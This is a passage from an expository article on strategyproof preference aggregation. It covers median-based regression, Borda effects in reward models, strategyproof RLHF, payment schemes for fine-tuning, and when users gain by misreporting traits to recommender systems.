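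The repair fails even for ordinary lines with a slope and an intercept. In one example, the first person's answers are 0 at feature value 0 and 1 at feature value 4, and the second person's are 1 at feature value 1 and 0 at feature value 2. The second person can reduce their average error from 5/8 to 1/2 by reporting 1 at both feature values. Dekel and colleagues suspect that for richer models no method without payments can be both approximately strategyproof and reasonably accurate, because of impossibility results similar to the one for voting.

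Payments would solve the problem for any loss function. If each person pays the error that the chosen model causes the others, minus a sum that their own report cannot affect, everyone wants to minimize the total error. But coalitions can still cheat, and Dekel and colleagues consider payments to and from internet users a serious practical obstacle.

### How much accuracy honesty costs

If each person again gives one report and everyone is honest, the least-squares model has the smallest total squared error. A strategyproof rule has to differ from least squares, and its approximation ratio is the largest possible ratio of its squared error to that minimum.

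For the five users, the total squared error is 34 at the mean and 39 at the median, or 15 per cent more. The gap is larger when a bare majority clusters at one end. If 51 users want 0 and 50 want 10, the median is 0 and its squared error is 1.98 times that of the mean. This ratio never exceeds 2.

For models with features, Chen and colleagues showed that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 in general, but the best ratio they could guarantee was n, the number of users. Huang and colleagues closed this gap in 2026. They showed that for a model with d coefficients, including the intercept, the best deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio of exactly d + 1, regardless of the number of users.

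Their rule minimizes a weighted sum of absolute errors. The weights depend on a quantity that statisticians call leverage. The leverage τᵢ of user i is the amount by which the least-squares prediction for this user moves when their report moves by 1. In the case of the mean, it is 1/n for everyone. Users with unusual features have more, and all the leverages together add up to d. The rule chooses the model that minimizes

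√τ₁ |error of user 1| + √τ₂ |error of user 2| + ... + √τₙ |error of user n|.

Leverage depends only on the public features, so the rule is group strategyproof by Chen and colleagues' result. When the model is a single number, all the weights are equal and the rule returns a median.

The weights matter when users' features differ a lot. Suppose a chatbot gives a number of examples equal to a slope times the question's difficulty. Eleven users ask questions of difficulty 1 and want one example each, and a twelfth asks a question of difficulty 10 and wants none. Minimizing unweighted absolute errors gives a slope of 1, so the twelfth user receives ten unwanted examples and the total squared error is 100. With the weights, the slope is 0 and the total squared error is 11. Least squares would reduce it to 9.9.

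The proof of the d + 1 guarantee is short. Write the errors of all n users as one list, with r* for the errors under least squares and r for the errors under the new rule. The list r has two perpendicular parts. One lies outside the space of possible predictions, so no choice of coefficients can change it, and it has the same length as r*. The other part, p, is the one that the choice of model affects. Let W be the weighted sum that the rule minimizes. Then

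‖p‖ ≤ W(r) ≤ W(r*) ≤ √d ‖r*‖.

The first inequality holds because an error of 1 for user i contributes a vector of length √τᵢ to the part that the model can affect. The second holds because the chosen model has the smallest W. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the leverages add up to d. Squaring gives ‖p‖² ≤ d‖r*‖², and adding the unchangeable part gives a total of at most (d + 1)‖r*‖². The researchers proposed the weights, and one of OpenAI's GPT models derived this guarantee.

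To show that no rule does better, Huang and colleagues consider d + 1 users and a model whose predictions for them must add up to zero. If the reports add up to t instead, the model cannot fit everyone. Least squares gives each user an equal share of the error, for a total squared error of t²/(d + 1), but each user can then gain by misreporting to shift their share onto the others. Huang and colleagues prove that any rule that removes this incentive has a squared error of about t² when averaged over many possible sets of reports, d + 1 times the error of least squares.

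The guarantee is useful for models with few coefficients. For a linear model with 4,096 coefficients, it only limits the squared error to at most 4,097 times the smallest possible. The error on real data may be far below that limit, as in the examples above, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Making honesty best on average

A system can also choose the model partly at random. Honesty then only has to be best on average, so a lie may help a user in some draws if it hurts them enough in others. For a single number, the best such rule returns the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns a randomly chosen user's report.

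Suppose the user who wants 9 exaggerates by 1. Half the time the system uses the mean, which moves 0.2 closer to 9, so the average gain is 0.1. One time in ten it uses this user's own report, which is now off by 1, so the average loss is also 0.1 and the user gains nothing by lying. The expected squared error is 51, or 1.5 times that of the mean. The median's error is lower for these five users, at 39, but in the worst case it is twice that of the mean.

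Huang and colleagues extend this idea to any number of coefficients, d. The system randomly draws about d/2 users, favouring sets of users with different features. Among the models that fit their reports exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest squared error over all users. The drawn users cannot improve on an exact fit, and the others have less influence than under least squares. The ratio is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d, rounded up. No other rule can guarantee a lower ratio under the same assumptions.

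| Coefficients | Best ratio without randomness | Best ratio with randomness, if users mind errors in proportion to their size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

The improvement depends on how users feel about large errors. If the user who wants 9 minds the square of the error, exaggerating by 1 brings an average gain of 0.78 when the system uses the mean and an average loss of only 0.1 when it uses the user's own report, so this user will lie. Huang and colleagues prove that no random rule can improve on d + 1 for such users. For every other power of the error, some random rule does better than d + 1. The designer therefore has to know how strongly users dislike large errors, which probably varies from user to user. The median and the leverage-weighted rule require only that preferences be single-peaked.

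### Do people respond to these incentives?

Strategyproof rules only help if people notice that they gain nothing by lying. Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) tested this in *Strategic behavior in regressions* with 96 students, who played 48 rounds in groups of eight. In each round, every student had a publicly known "income" between 2 and 16 and a private "contribution", equal to the income plus a random number with a variance of 4. The students reported their contributions, and a computer fitted a line to the reports. Each student earned more money the closer the line came to their true contribution.

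Half the groups used least squares. The others used the resistant line, a strategyproof method that extends the median to two dimensions. It splits the users into those with low and high values of the feature, then finds the line with as many reports above it as below it in each set. The true line had an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

| | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 |
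| Average fitted intercept | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average fitted slope | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Least squares would have led to higher earnings if everyone had been honest, but in practice the lies reduced earnings by more than its greater accuracy raised them. When the researchers looked at each income separately, the resistant line's earnings advantage was statistically clear only for the two highest incomes. In the published version, Perote and colleagues (2015) say more cautiously that participants never earned less with the resistant line.

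The students in the least-squares groups had read instructions with worked examples of profitable lies. In one example, a participant raised their earnings from 0.7 to 3.9 by reporting 2.3 instead of 10. People who had not seen such examples might exaggerate less.

Students also misreported under the resistant line, and the misreporting hardly declined over the 48 rounds. The method used only the three lowest and three highest incomes, so students with incomes of 8 and 10 had no influence on the line. Their reports were still off by 1.42 and 1.26 on average, about as much as everyone else's, so much of the remaining misreporting was probably confusion or experimentation, which a better incentive cannot remove.

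## One shared reward model for a language model

The guarantees for medians assume single-peaked preferences. Preferences over chatbot replies rarely have this shape, because people disagree about tone, length, accuracy and politics all at once. Developers still usually fit one reward model to the comparisons from all their labelers (the people who compare replies) and use it to train one language model.

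### From comparisons to scores

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each reply a score r and turns the scores of two replies, a and b, into the probability that a person picks a:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The predicted chance that a person chooses one reply over the other depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A neural network computes each score from the prompt and the reply, so the model can also score replies that nobody has compared.

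The formula describes a single person who sometimes wavers. When a developer pools many people's answers, disagreement between people looks the same as wavering. If 73 per cent of labelers always choose a and the rest always choose b, the fitted model is the same as for one person who chooses a 73 per cent of the time.

### A hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a shared reward model ranks replies by the Borda count when people differ in ways the data does not record. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

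The connection follows from the fitting step. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons with b that a wins. If every pair comes up equally often and the model can give each reply any score, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each reply a,

sum over all b of P(a over b) = sum over all b of p(a, b).

The right side is the Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left side grows with r(a), so replies with more wins get higher scores.

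The Borda count gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. With made-up numbers, suppose this information is worth 10 points to a fifth of students and minus 1 point to the rest, for whom it only makes the reply longer. It is worth 1.2 points on average, yet a reply that includes it loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with one that doesn't.

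The Borda count also rewards false rankings. Suppose five labelers rank four replies from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. One of the two who prefer B then reports B, C, D, A instead.

| Reply | Points if all are honest | Points after one false ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

The false ranking makes B the winner, although three of the five labelers prefer A to every other reply. The lie works only because the labelers also rank C and D. If they ranked only A and B, A would win by three votes to two, and no one could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins. People who can choose which comparisons to supply therefore have another way to influence the result.

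Whether lying helps the user also depends on how the system uses the scores. In the example, the system always gives the reply with the highest score. Suppose it instead draws two of the four replies at random and picks between them with the Bradley–Terry probability. If everyone is honest, users see A 43 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 17 per cent. After the false ranking, A falls to 37 per cent, B stays at 40, C rises to 20 and D to 3. The user who lied now sees their second choice, A, less often, and sees replies they like less more often.

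*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this result. When answers contain no noise and each person has the same influence on every query, pooled training amounts on average to a random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn person decides. This rule is strategyproof, but reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring replies, which brings back the incentive to misreport.

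### How much damage one labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which k labelers each compare n pairs of replies. Each reply has d known features, and its reward to a labeler is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that only the labeler knows. An honest labeler's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their true weights, while a strategic labeler answers as someone with different weights would. The developer looks for the policy (the rule by which the language model picks its replies) that gives labelers the highest average reward, but each labeler cares only about their own reward.

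An example with two labelers and two replies shows how a labeler can gain by lying. Reply a has the value 1/2 on both of two features, while reply b has 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total reward is 1 for reply a and 3/4 for reply b, so the system chooses a, which gives the first labeler a reward of 1/2. If this labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for reply a falls to 1/2. The system then chooses b, and the liar's true reward rises to 3/4. In a similar example, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler, because reply a appears to have no value to the liar.

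The harm to others can be far greater than the liar's gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this using a feature that no labeler cares about. To put numbers on their construction, let that feature be rhyme, and suppose that ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, while an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product. One reply scores 0.9999 for accuracy and 0 for both rhyme and product mentions. The other is useless but scores 0.99995 for rhyme and, because it hints at the product, 0.01 for product mentions.

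When every labeler answers honestly, the accurate reply wins with a total reward of 9.999 to the rhyming reply's 0.01. If the eleventh labeler instead answers as if they put a weight of 10 on rhyme and 0 on everything else, the rhyming reply wins with a reported total of 9.9995. The true total reward then falls from 9.999 to 0.01, and the eleventh labeler receives all of that 0.01.

A labeler choosing between pairs of replies can convey a large weight on a feature by always picking the reply that is better on it. When two replies differ by one point on the feature, a labeler with a weight of 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a labeler with a weight of 10 picks it almost every time.

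The liar in this example needs a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. A developer could prevent that by rescaling every labeler's weights to the same overall length, and the accurate reply would then win easily. But rescaling would not remove the incentive to lie, because the lie in the two-labeler example still works afterward, by 0.53 to 0.50.

### Why strategyproof training can be so inaccurate

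Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof training method does badly in some cases. Their proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible reply to a single prompt, with its own feature, so the labelers' weights can express any ranking. A labeler's reward is 1 for their favorite reply, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under such a rule either one fixed voter decides the winner or at most two candidates can ever win.

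Both kinds of rule can fail badly. Suppose the rule always picks the first labeler's favorite reply, and that labeler ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The rule picks a, which is worth 1 to the first labeler and almost nothing to the others, although b would have been worth about 1 to all k labelers. A rule that only chooses between two replies fails when everyone wants some other reply.

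The average reward in the bad case is about 1/k, when it could have been about 1. The loss is therefore at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, and no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the achievable reward, or 10 per cent with ten labelers. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because this limit holds even when the system knows every reported ranking exactly.

Choosing at random does not help either. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictators and votes between two fixed options. If every labeler has a different favorite but all share the same second choice, a random dictator picks one of the favorites and again achieves only about 1/k. When rewards cannot be negative, a random dictator also achieves at least 1/k on average, because each labeler gets their favorite with probability 1/k, so the bound is exact.

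These are worst cases, and obeying one labeler does little harm if labelers mostly agree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also warns against applying voting theorems too directly to language models. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an enormous range of related replies, and it changes while developers collect the data.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one way around the theorem. In their setting, the model only chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. People's preferences determine a separate vote on each choice. This is strategyproof because nobody can gain by voting against their own preference when there are only two options. A chatbot that can write any reply has far more than two options.

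Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a method is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favorite item from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. The median works this way. In the earlier example with five users, the user who wants 9 has a menu of values from 3 to 4.

This suggests that the impossibility result depends on everyone sharing one policy, although that is an inference from the proofs and not a result in either paper. With a shared policy, one behavior must be every labeler's favorite from their own menu, so the menus have to be small. If each labeler had a separate policy, every menu could contain all possible behaviors, and each labeler in the examples above could have their favorite reply. The formula (k − 1)/k fits this reading, since it gives a loss of zero when k is 1. The inference covers only the own-output motive.

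### The pessimistic median

To keep a single policy, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make a labeler's answers most probable.)

1. Fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry weights to each labeler's answers.
2. Around each labeler's estimate, mark out the range of weights that are consistent with the answers. With n comparisons, the width of this range is of order √(d/n).
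3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Do this for every combination of weights within the ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Rate each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

In the example with the eleven labelers, the false enthusiasm for rhyme has no effect under this method. Ten of the eleven weights on rhyme are 0, so the median is 0 whatever the liar reports.

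The guarantees require that the average features of the possible policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so that the developer can set each feature anywhere between its limits without affecting the others. For example, if the features are humor and detail, the language model must be able to combine any amount of humor with any amount of detail. The best policy then has maximum humor if the median weight on humor is positive and minimum humor if the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, in which nobody gains by voting for the side they oppose.

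A labeler can benefit from lying if replies must trade one feature off against another. Suppose three labelers choose between a reply with only humor and one with only detail.

| Labeler | True weight on humor | True weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2.5 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2.5 |

When the labelers answer honestly, the system chooses detail, which the second and third labelers prefer. If the first labeler instead reports a weight of 5 on humor, the median for humor rises to 3, the system chooses humor, and the first labeler's reward increases from 1 to 2.

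Features often compete in real replies, since a reply cannot be both as short and as thorough as possible. The impossibility proof relies on the same kind of conflict, because showing one reply more often means showing another less often. The box assumption rules out such conflicts, which is why the median can avoid the impossibility result.

Even with the assumption, the method is exactly strategyproof only if the system knows each labeler's reported weights. When it has to estimate them, a labeler who mildly likes humor may exaggerate so that an estimation error does not turn the weight negative. Leaving out constants, the most that labeler i can gain by lying is, with high probability,

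κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, and κᵢ is larger when the replies shown to this labeler cover the possible policies poorly. Labelers cannot change κᵢ, because it does not depend on their answers. Giving each labeler four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain from misreporting. The remaining incentive is also fairly harmless. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers who use a strategy that is best whatever the others do may exaggerate a weight but never reverse its sign, and that the accuracy guarantee still holds.

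That guarantee limits the average reward lost compared with the best policy. Again without constants, the limit is

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k κ* √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeler with the worst coverage.

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean. It shrinks as labelers join if their tastes are spread evenly around the mean, but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the mean weight on this information is 1.2 and the median is −1, and recruiting more students would not make the two converge.

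The second term grows with the number of labelers. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to answer about 100 times as many questions to keep the term constant. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both guarantees to tasks with several steps, but did not test the method on a language model.

### Charging people for their influence

A developer can also keep a rule that rewards lying and charge people for their influence. Park and colleagues consider labelers who report a probability for each of two replies instead of picking one. In their example, one labeler gives the first reply 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. The system takes the lowest probability anyone reports for each reply, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and scales these to add up to 1, so the first reply gets 1/3. If that labeler reports 13/15 instead, the first reply gets 0.6, which is what the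 labeler wants, however many others there are.

Park and colleagues remove this incentive with a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool of auction theory. The system chooses the outcome p* with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Labeler i then pays for the harm their report does to the others:

cᵢ = (total distance of the others' reports from p*) − (the smallest total they could have had without labeler i).

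If distance is squared, the chosen value for the five users who want 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 is their mean, 5. Without the user who wants 9, the mean would be 4 and the others' total squared distance would be 14 instead of 18, so this user pays the difference, 4. By reporting 29, the user could move the mean to 9 and reduce their own squared distance from 16 to 0, but their payment would rise from 4 to 100.

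In this example, an honest user pays a quarter of the squared distance between the outcome and what they want. The user who wants 4 pays 0.25, while the user who wants 9 gets the worst result and pays the most. The scheme also assumes that everyone puts the same money value on a unit of distance. A campaigner who cares much more about the outcome may find lying worth the extra payment.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more commercial setting, in which several groups, such as the departments of a company, share one fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The training rule maximizes the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving far from the original language model.

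Without payments, groups can gain by lying under this rule in almost every case. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group likes some replies more than others and gives even the worst a reward above zero, it can always gain by reporting a lower reward for the worst one. Suppose one group values two replies at 1 and 0.5, and another group of the same size values them at 0.5 and 1. The original model gives each reply half the time, and so does the trained model if both groups report truthfully. If the first group instead reports 1 and 0, then under a standard penalty with a strength of 1, the trained model gives that group's preferred reply 62 per cent of the time. The group's true average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.81. Sun and colleagues also show that groups that already give their worst reply zero can usually gain from another lie if the penalty is smooth enough.

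With a payment similar to Park and colleagues', every group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly. No honest group is worse off than if it received nothing and paid nothing. For the common penalties, any other payment that makes honesty best differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If the system misjudges rewards by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

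Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model released by Meta. One experiment had two groups, one that wanted harmless replies and one that wanted humorous ones. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its difference from the other group. When payments were added, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried. But the groups were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether people would understand or respond to the payments.

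Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute because the developer must know what the model would have been without each group, which requires n extra training runs for n groups. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare only models saved during the main training run, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or the developer can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may mean that the developer has to pay some groups.

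Payments therefore look practical for a few organizations that already share a bill, but much less so for crowds of labelers. Most labelers work for wages, and the scheme would deduct from their pay an amount that depends on other people's answers, so nobody could tell them the amount in advance. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax labelers, or that a large technology company could adjust their pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

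Payments can also reward honest opinions, even when nobody can check them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These methods give a labeler who only wants to earn money a reason to answer carefully, but someone who wants to change the chatbot may be willing to give up the bonus.

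### Paying with influence instead of money

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replace money with influence. In each round, which might last a week, labelers report how likely it is that one reply is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average. It then observes which reply customers actually preferred and reduces each labeler's weight:

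new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The number α sets how much weight a labeler loses for an error. A labeler who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report what they believe. Someone who believes that a reply has a 70 per cent chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they report 1. Over many rounds, the system's average error also approaches or falls below that of the best single labeler. A plain average does not guarantee this, because it weights all labelers equally, whatever their past errors.

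Hao and Duan find that the median fails in their setting. This does not contradict the results for a single shared value, because Hao and Duan's labelers have a different goal. Each wants the system to choose their own report, regardless of its content, so they all converge on an arbitrary common answer.

The guarantee of honesty also assumes that labelers want influence for its own sake. A labeler who wants to change the chatbot could build up weight by answering honestly, then use it by lying in the last round, when there is no later weight to lose. Hao and Duan did not test this possibility in their simulations, because they generated both the labelers' opinions and the customers' preferences at random.

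The method also treats the customers' choice as the right answer, so a labeler who honestly reports an unusual taste loses influence in the same way as one who lies or makes mistakes.

### What counts as a false answer

Whether that is a flaw depends on why the developer asks people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers, and what counts as a false answer depends on the role.

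A developer may use labelers to extend its judgment to cases it has no time to decide. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. One of its criteria for choosing labelers was whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. Labelers in this role give the wrong answer if they sincerely report their own taste when they know the developer would disagree.

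In a second role, labelers provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work on RLHF in this category because the company let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. A false answer in this role is one the labeler does not believe. For example, a labeler asked whether most people would find something offensive should say yes if they think most people would, even if they personally find nothing offensive. Hao and Duan's weights suit this role because they reward accurate predictions of other people's choices.

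Labelers may also have the authority to help decide how the system should behave, like members of a small legislature. Coyne argues that they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their answers. Those answers are then decisions, which no outside fact could prove wrong, so an answer can be false only if it misstates the labeler's own preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this standard.

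The labelers' role also determines how much a developer needs strategyproof training. A developer who wants labelers to extend its own judgment can check their answers against its own and overrule them. When labelers hold authority, overruling them or giving their answers less weight because they disagree with the developer would defeat the purpose of asking, so the training method has to remove their reason to lie.

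Instructions often leave the labeler's role unclear. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT labelers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that these instructions could refer to company policy, community standards or the labeler's own view. Two labelers who interpret them differently can honestly give opposite answers, and a developer who sees only the answers cannot tell such disagreement from manipulation.

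## A model that serves only the user who trains it

Giving each user a separate model removes the conflict between labelers who have to share one policy. In the example with five users, when each received what they had reported, none could improve their own value by lying.

That conclusion assumes that honest answers lead to a model with no systematic error for this user, and that the platform has the same goals as the user. Either assumption can be false even if nobody else's reports affect the result.

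Systematic errors are common because designers often introduce them on purpose, to reduce noise. Suppose a chatbot starts from a default level of detail of 5 and moves only 80 per cent of the way towards the average of a user's answers, because a few answers are unreliable. A user who wants 9 gets 8.2 on average by answering honestly, but 9 by answering 10. The result is equally noisy either way, so the user gains by exaggerating. (A model that the system pulls towards other people's average creates the same incentive.)

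### How a false trait can improve a prediction

Platforms often use personal traits, such as age or the websites a person has visited, to predict what that person wants. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022), in *On incentive-compatible estimators*, ask whether users should report such traits honestly. In their model, the platform fits a regression to other people's data, and the user's report determines only which prediction the user receives. The platform and the user both want that prediction to be as close as possible to the user's ideal.

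Each trait x is either present (1) or absent (0). A person's ideal is a baseline plus the effects of the traits they have. The platform estimates the baseline b₀ and the effects b₁, b₂ and so on by minimising

average of (ideal − b₀ − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂ − ...)² + penalty,

where the penalty adds up three charges for every trait:

- a fixed fee if the estimated effect is not zero, which makes the platform drop traits with small effects
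- a charge proportional to the size of the effect (the Lasso), which drops small effects and shrinks the others
- a charge proportional to the square of the effect (ridge regression), which shrinks all effects but drops none.

Statisticians use such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, especially if they expect only a few of many traits to matter.

To see how lying can help, suppose three traits affect how much detail people want from a chatbot. The platform has enough data to measure every effect exactly, but it applies a fixed penalty for each effect it includes in the model, so it drops any effect smaller than 2. All combinations of traits are equally common in its data.

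| Trait | True effect on the ideal level of detail | Effect in the platform's model |
|---|---|---|
| Is a student | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Reads on a phone | −1.8 | 0 |
| Uses the chatbot at work | −1.8 | 0 |

A user with none of these traits wants 6. Half the people in the data read on a phone and half use the chatbot at work. Because the platform ignores these two traits, it lowers its baseline for everyone by half of each trait's effect, from 6 to 4.2. If the user reports honestly, they get 4.2, which is 1.8 too low. If they claim to be a student, they get 6.4, which is only 0.4 too high.

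Each dropped effect is small, but two in the same direction add up to a large error. The user can offset this error by lying about a trait that the platform kept. Eliaz and Spiegler show that this can't happen with one or two traits if measurement is exact and the only penalty is a fixed one. When the data are noisy, two traits are enough for it to happen, because the penalties make the platform underestimate effects on average.

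Users do best by reporting honestly in this model if the regression has no penalty. The model assumes normally distributed noise and equal amounts of data on every combination of traits, so the prediction is equally noisy whatever the user reports, and only its systematic error matters. A lie helps the user exactly when it moves the average prediction towards their ideal by less than twice the systematic error under honest reporting. An unpenalised regression has no systematic error when the user is honest, so any lie that changes the average prediction makes it worse.

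Eliaz and Spiegler remark that honesty is also best under ridge regression, and conclude that the incentive to lie comes from dropping traits. The remark contradicts their own condition for a profitable lie when there are two or more traits. Suppose being a student adds 1 to a user's ideal, reading on a phone subtracts 4, and a ridge penalty halves both effects. A user with neither trait who wants 6 gets 5.25 by being honest and 5.75 by claiming to be a student. Shrinking the effects can therefore make lying worthwhile even if the platform drops no traits.

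### What users have to believe before they lie

Whether a user expects to gain from a false report depends on what they believe about the effects of the traits. Eliaz and Spiegler compare several kinds of belief.

| The user's belief | Can the user expect to gain by lying? |
|---|---|
| At most one trait has any effect | No |
| The effects are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative | No |
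| The effects are independent and follow the same distribution, with an average above or below zero | Only if the user has many fewer or many more than half of the traits |
| Any other belief, such as knowing each effect exactly | Yes, for some beliefs and traits |

To benefit from lying, a user has to expect the prediction to be wrong in a particular direction. A user who does not know whether a trait raises or lowers the prediction cannot tell which lie would help.

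The third case applies to web browsing. Each trait is a cookie, a small file that records a visit to a website. Users can delete cookies but cannot easily fake them. Suppose a music service tracks 100 cookies, and each one raises the ideal number of rock songs in a 100-song playlist by one. A penalty shrinks each effect to 0.9, and the baseline rises from 0 to 5 to compensate.

| Cookies stored | Rock songs wanted | Rock songs received if honest | Best result after deleting cookies |
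|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 10.4 (by deleting 4) |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 (by deleting none) |
| 90 | 90 | 86 | 86 (by deleting none) |

The service's predictions are too close to the average. This doesn't affect a user with 50 cookies, and a user with 90 would like to add some but can't. Only a user with few cookies gains by deleting them, which is Eliaz and Spiegler's general conclusion.

They also state that comparing honesty with deleting all cookies is enough to tell whether deleting any helps. The example shows that this is not always true. Deleting four cookies helps the user who has 10, but deleting all of them would get that user 5 rock songs, which is further from 10 than the 14 they get by being honest.

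Few people could work out such a lie from the formula. But as Eliaz and Spiegler point out, users can delete their cookies and see whether the recommendations improve in the long run. Companies could also sell advice on how to manipulate the system, as they already do for search engines.

### Rare traits, skewed noise and large samples

Unpenalised regression removes the incentive to misreport only if the platform has similar amounts of data on different kinds of people. When it doesn't, users may prefer a biased prediction to a noisy one, as Eliaz and Spiegler note in an earlier paper, *The Model Selection Curse* (2018). Suppose a trait raises a user's ideal by 1, and the platform has data on two people with the trait and 1,000 without it. If each data point has a variance of 4, an honest user with the trait faces an expected squared error of 4/2 = 2. By hiding the trait, this user can cut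 the error to 1² + 4/1,000, or about 1. People in small groups may therefore have a reason to pass as members of the majority, even though the platform is trying to serve them well.

That paper's main result covers a single trait and equal amounts of data. If the noise is symmetric, honesty is best despite the penalty, because the only possible lie overcorrects. If the noise is skewed, honesty may not be best. Suppose the platform has one data point from a person with the trait and one from a person without it. Each data point is usually 1 too low, but one time in ten it is 9 too high. The trait again raises the ideal by 1, and the platform uses the trait only if the two data points differ by at least 10.

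The platform uses the trait only when the data point for the person with the trait is 9 too high and the other is 1 too low. A user who honestly reports the trait then gets a prediction that is 9 too high, while one who hides it gets one that is 2 too low. In all other cases, the report makes no difference, so hiding the trait is the better policy. Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

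They prove that this incentive can persist no matter how large the sample is. With a large sample, though, the user has little to gain, because noise almost never pushes a weak trait over the threshold.

*Should humans lie to machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2021) extends the analysis to large samples. It gives sufficient conditions under which honesty becomes optimal for users of the Lasso as the sample grows. According to Eliaz and Spiegler's summary, the penalty must change with the sample size at a suitable rate and must not be too low. The lower limit is surprising because the penalty makes lying worthwhile in the examples above. One plausible reason for it is that a weak penalty lets in many irrelevant traits with noisy effects, which a user could avoid by misreporting. The conditions also differ from those for accurate estimates, so a designer who has chosen the penalty for accuracy alone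 can't assume that honesty is optimal.

### Why users skip things they like

Most recommender systems learn from behaviour, such as clicks, rather than from direct questions. A click gives the user something to watch now and affects what the platform recommends later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game between one user and one platform.

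The platform first commits to an algorithm and a list of possible user types. The user knows both and decides how to respond to recommendations. After each response, the platform uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each type. A naive user always does what is best at that moment, while a strategic user considers what probabilities the platform will eventually assign and which recommendations will follow from them.

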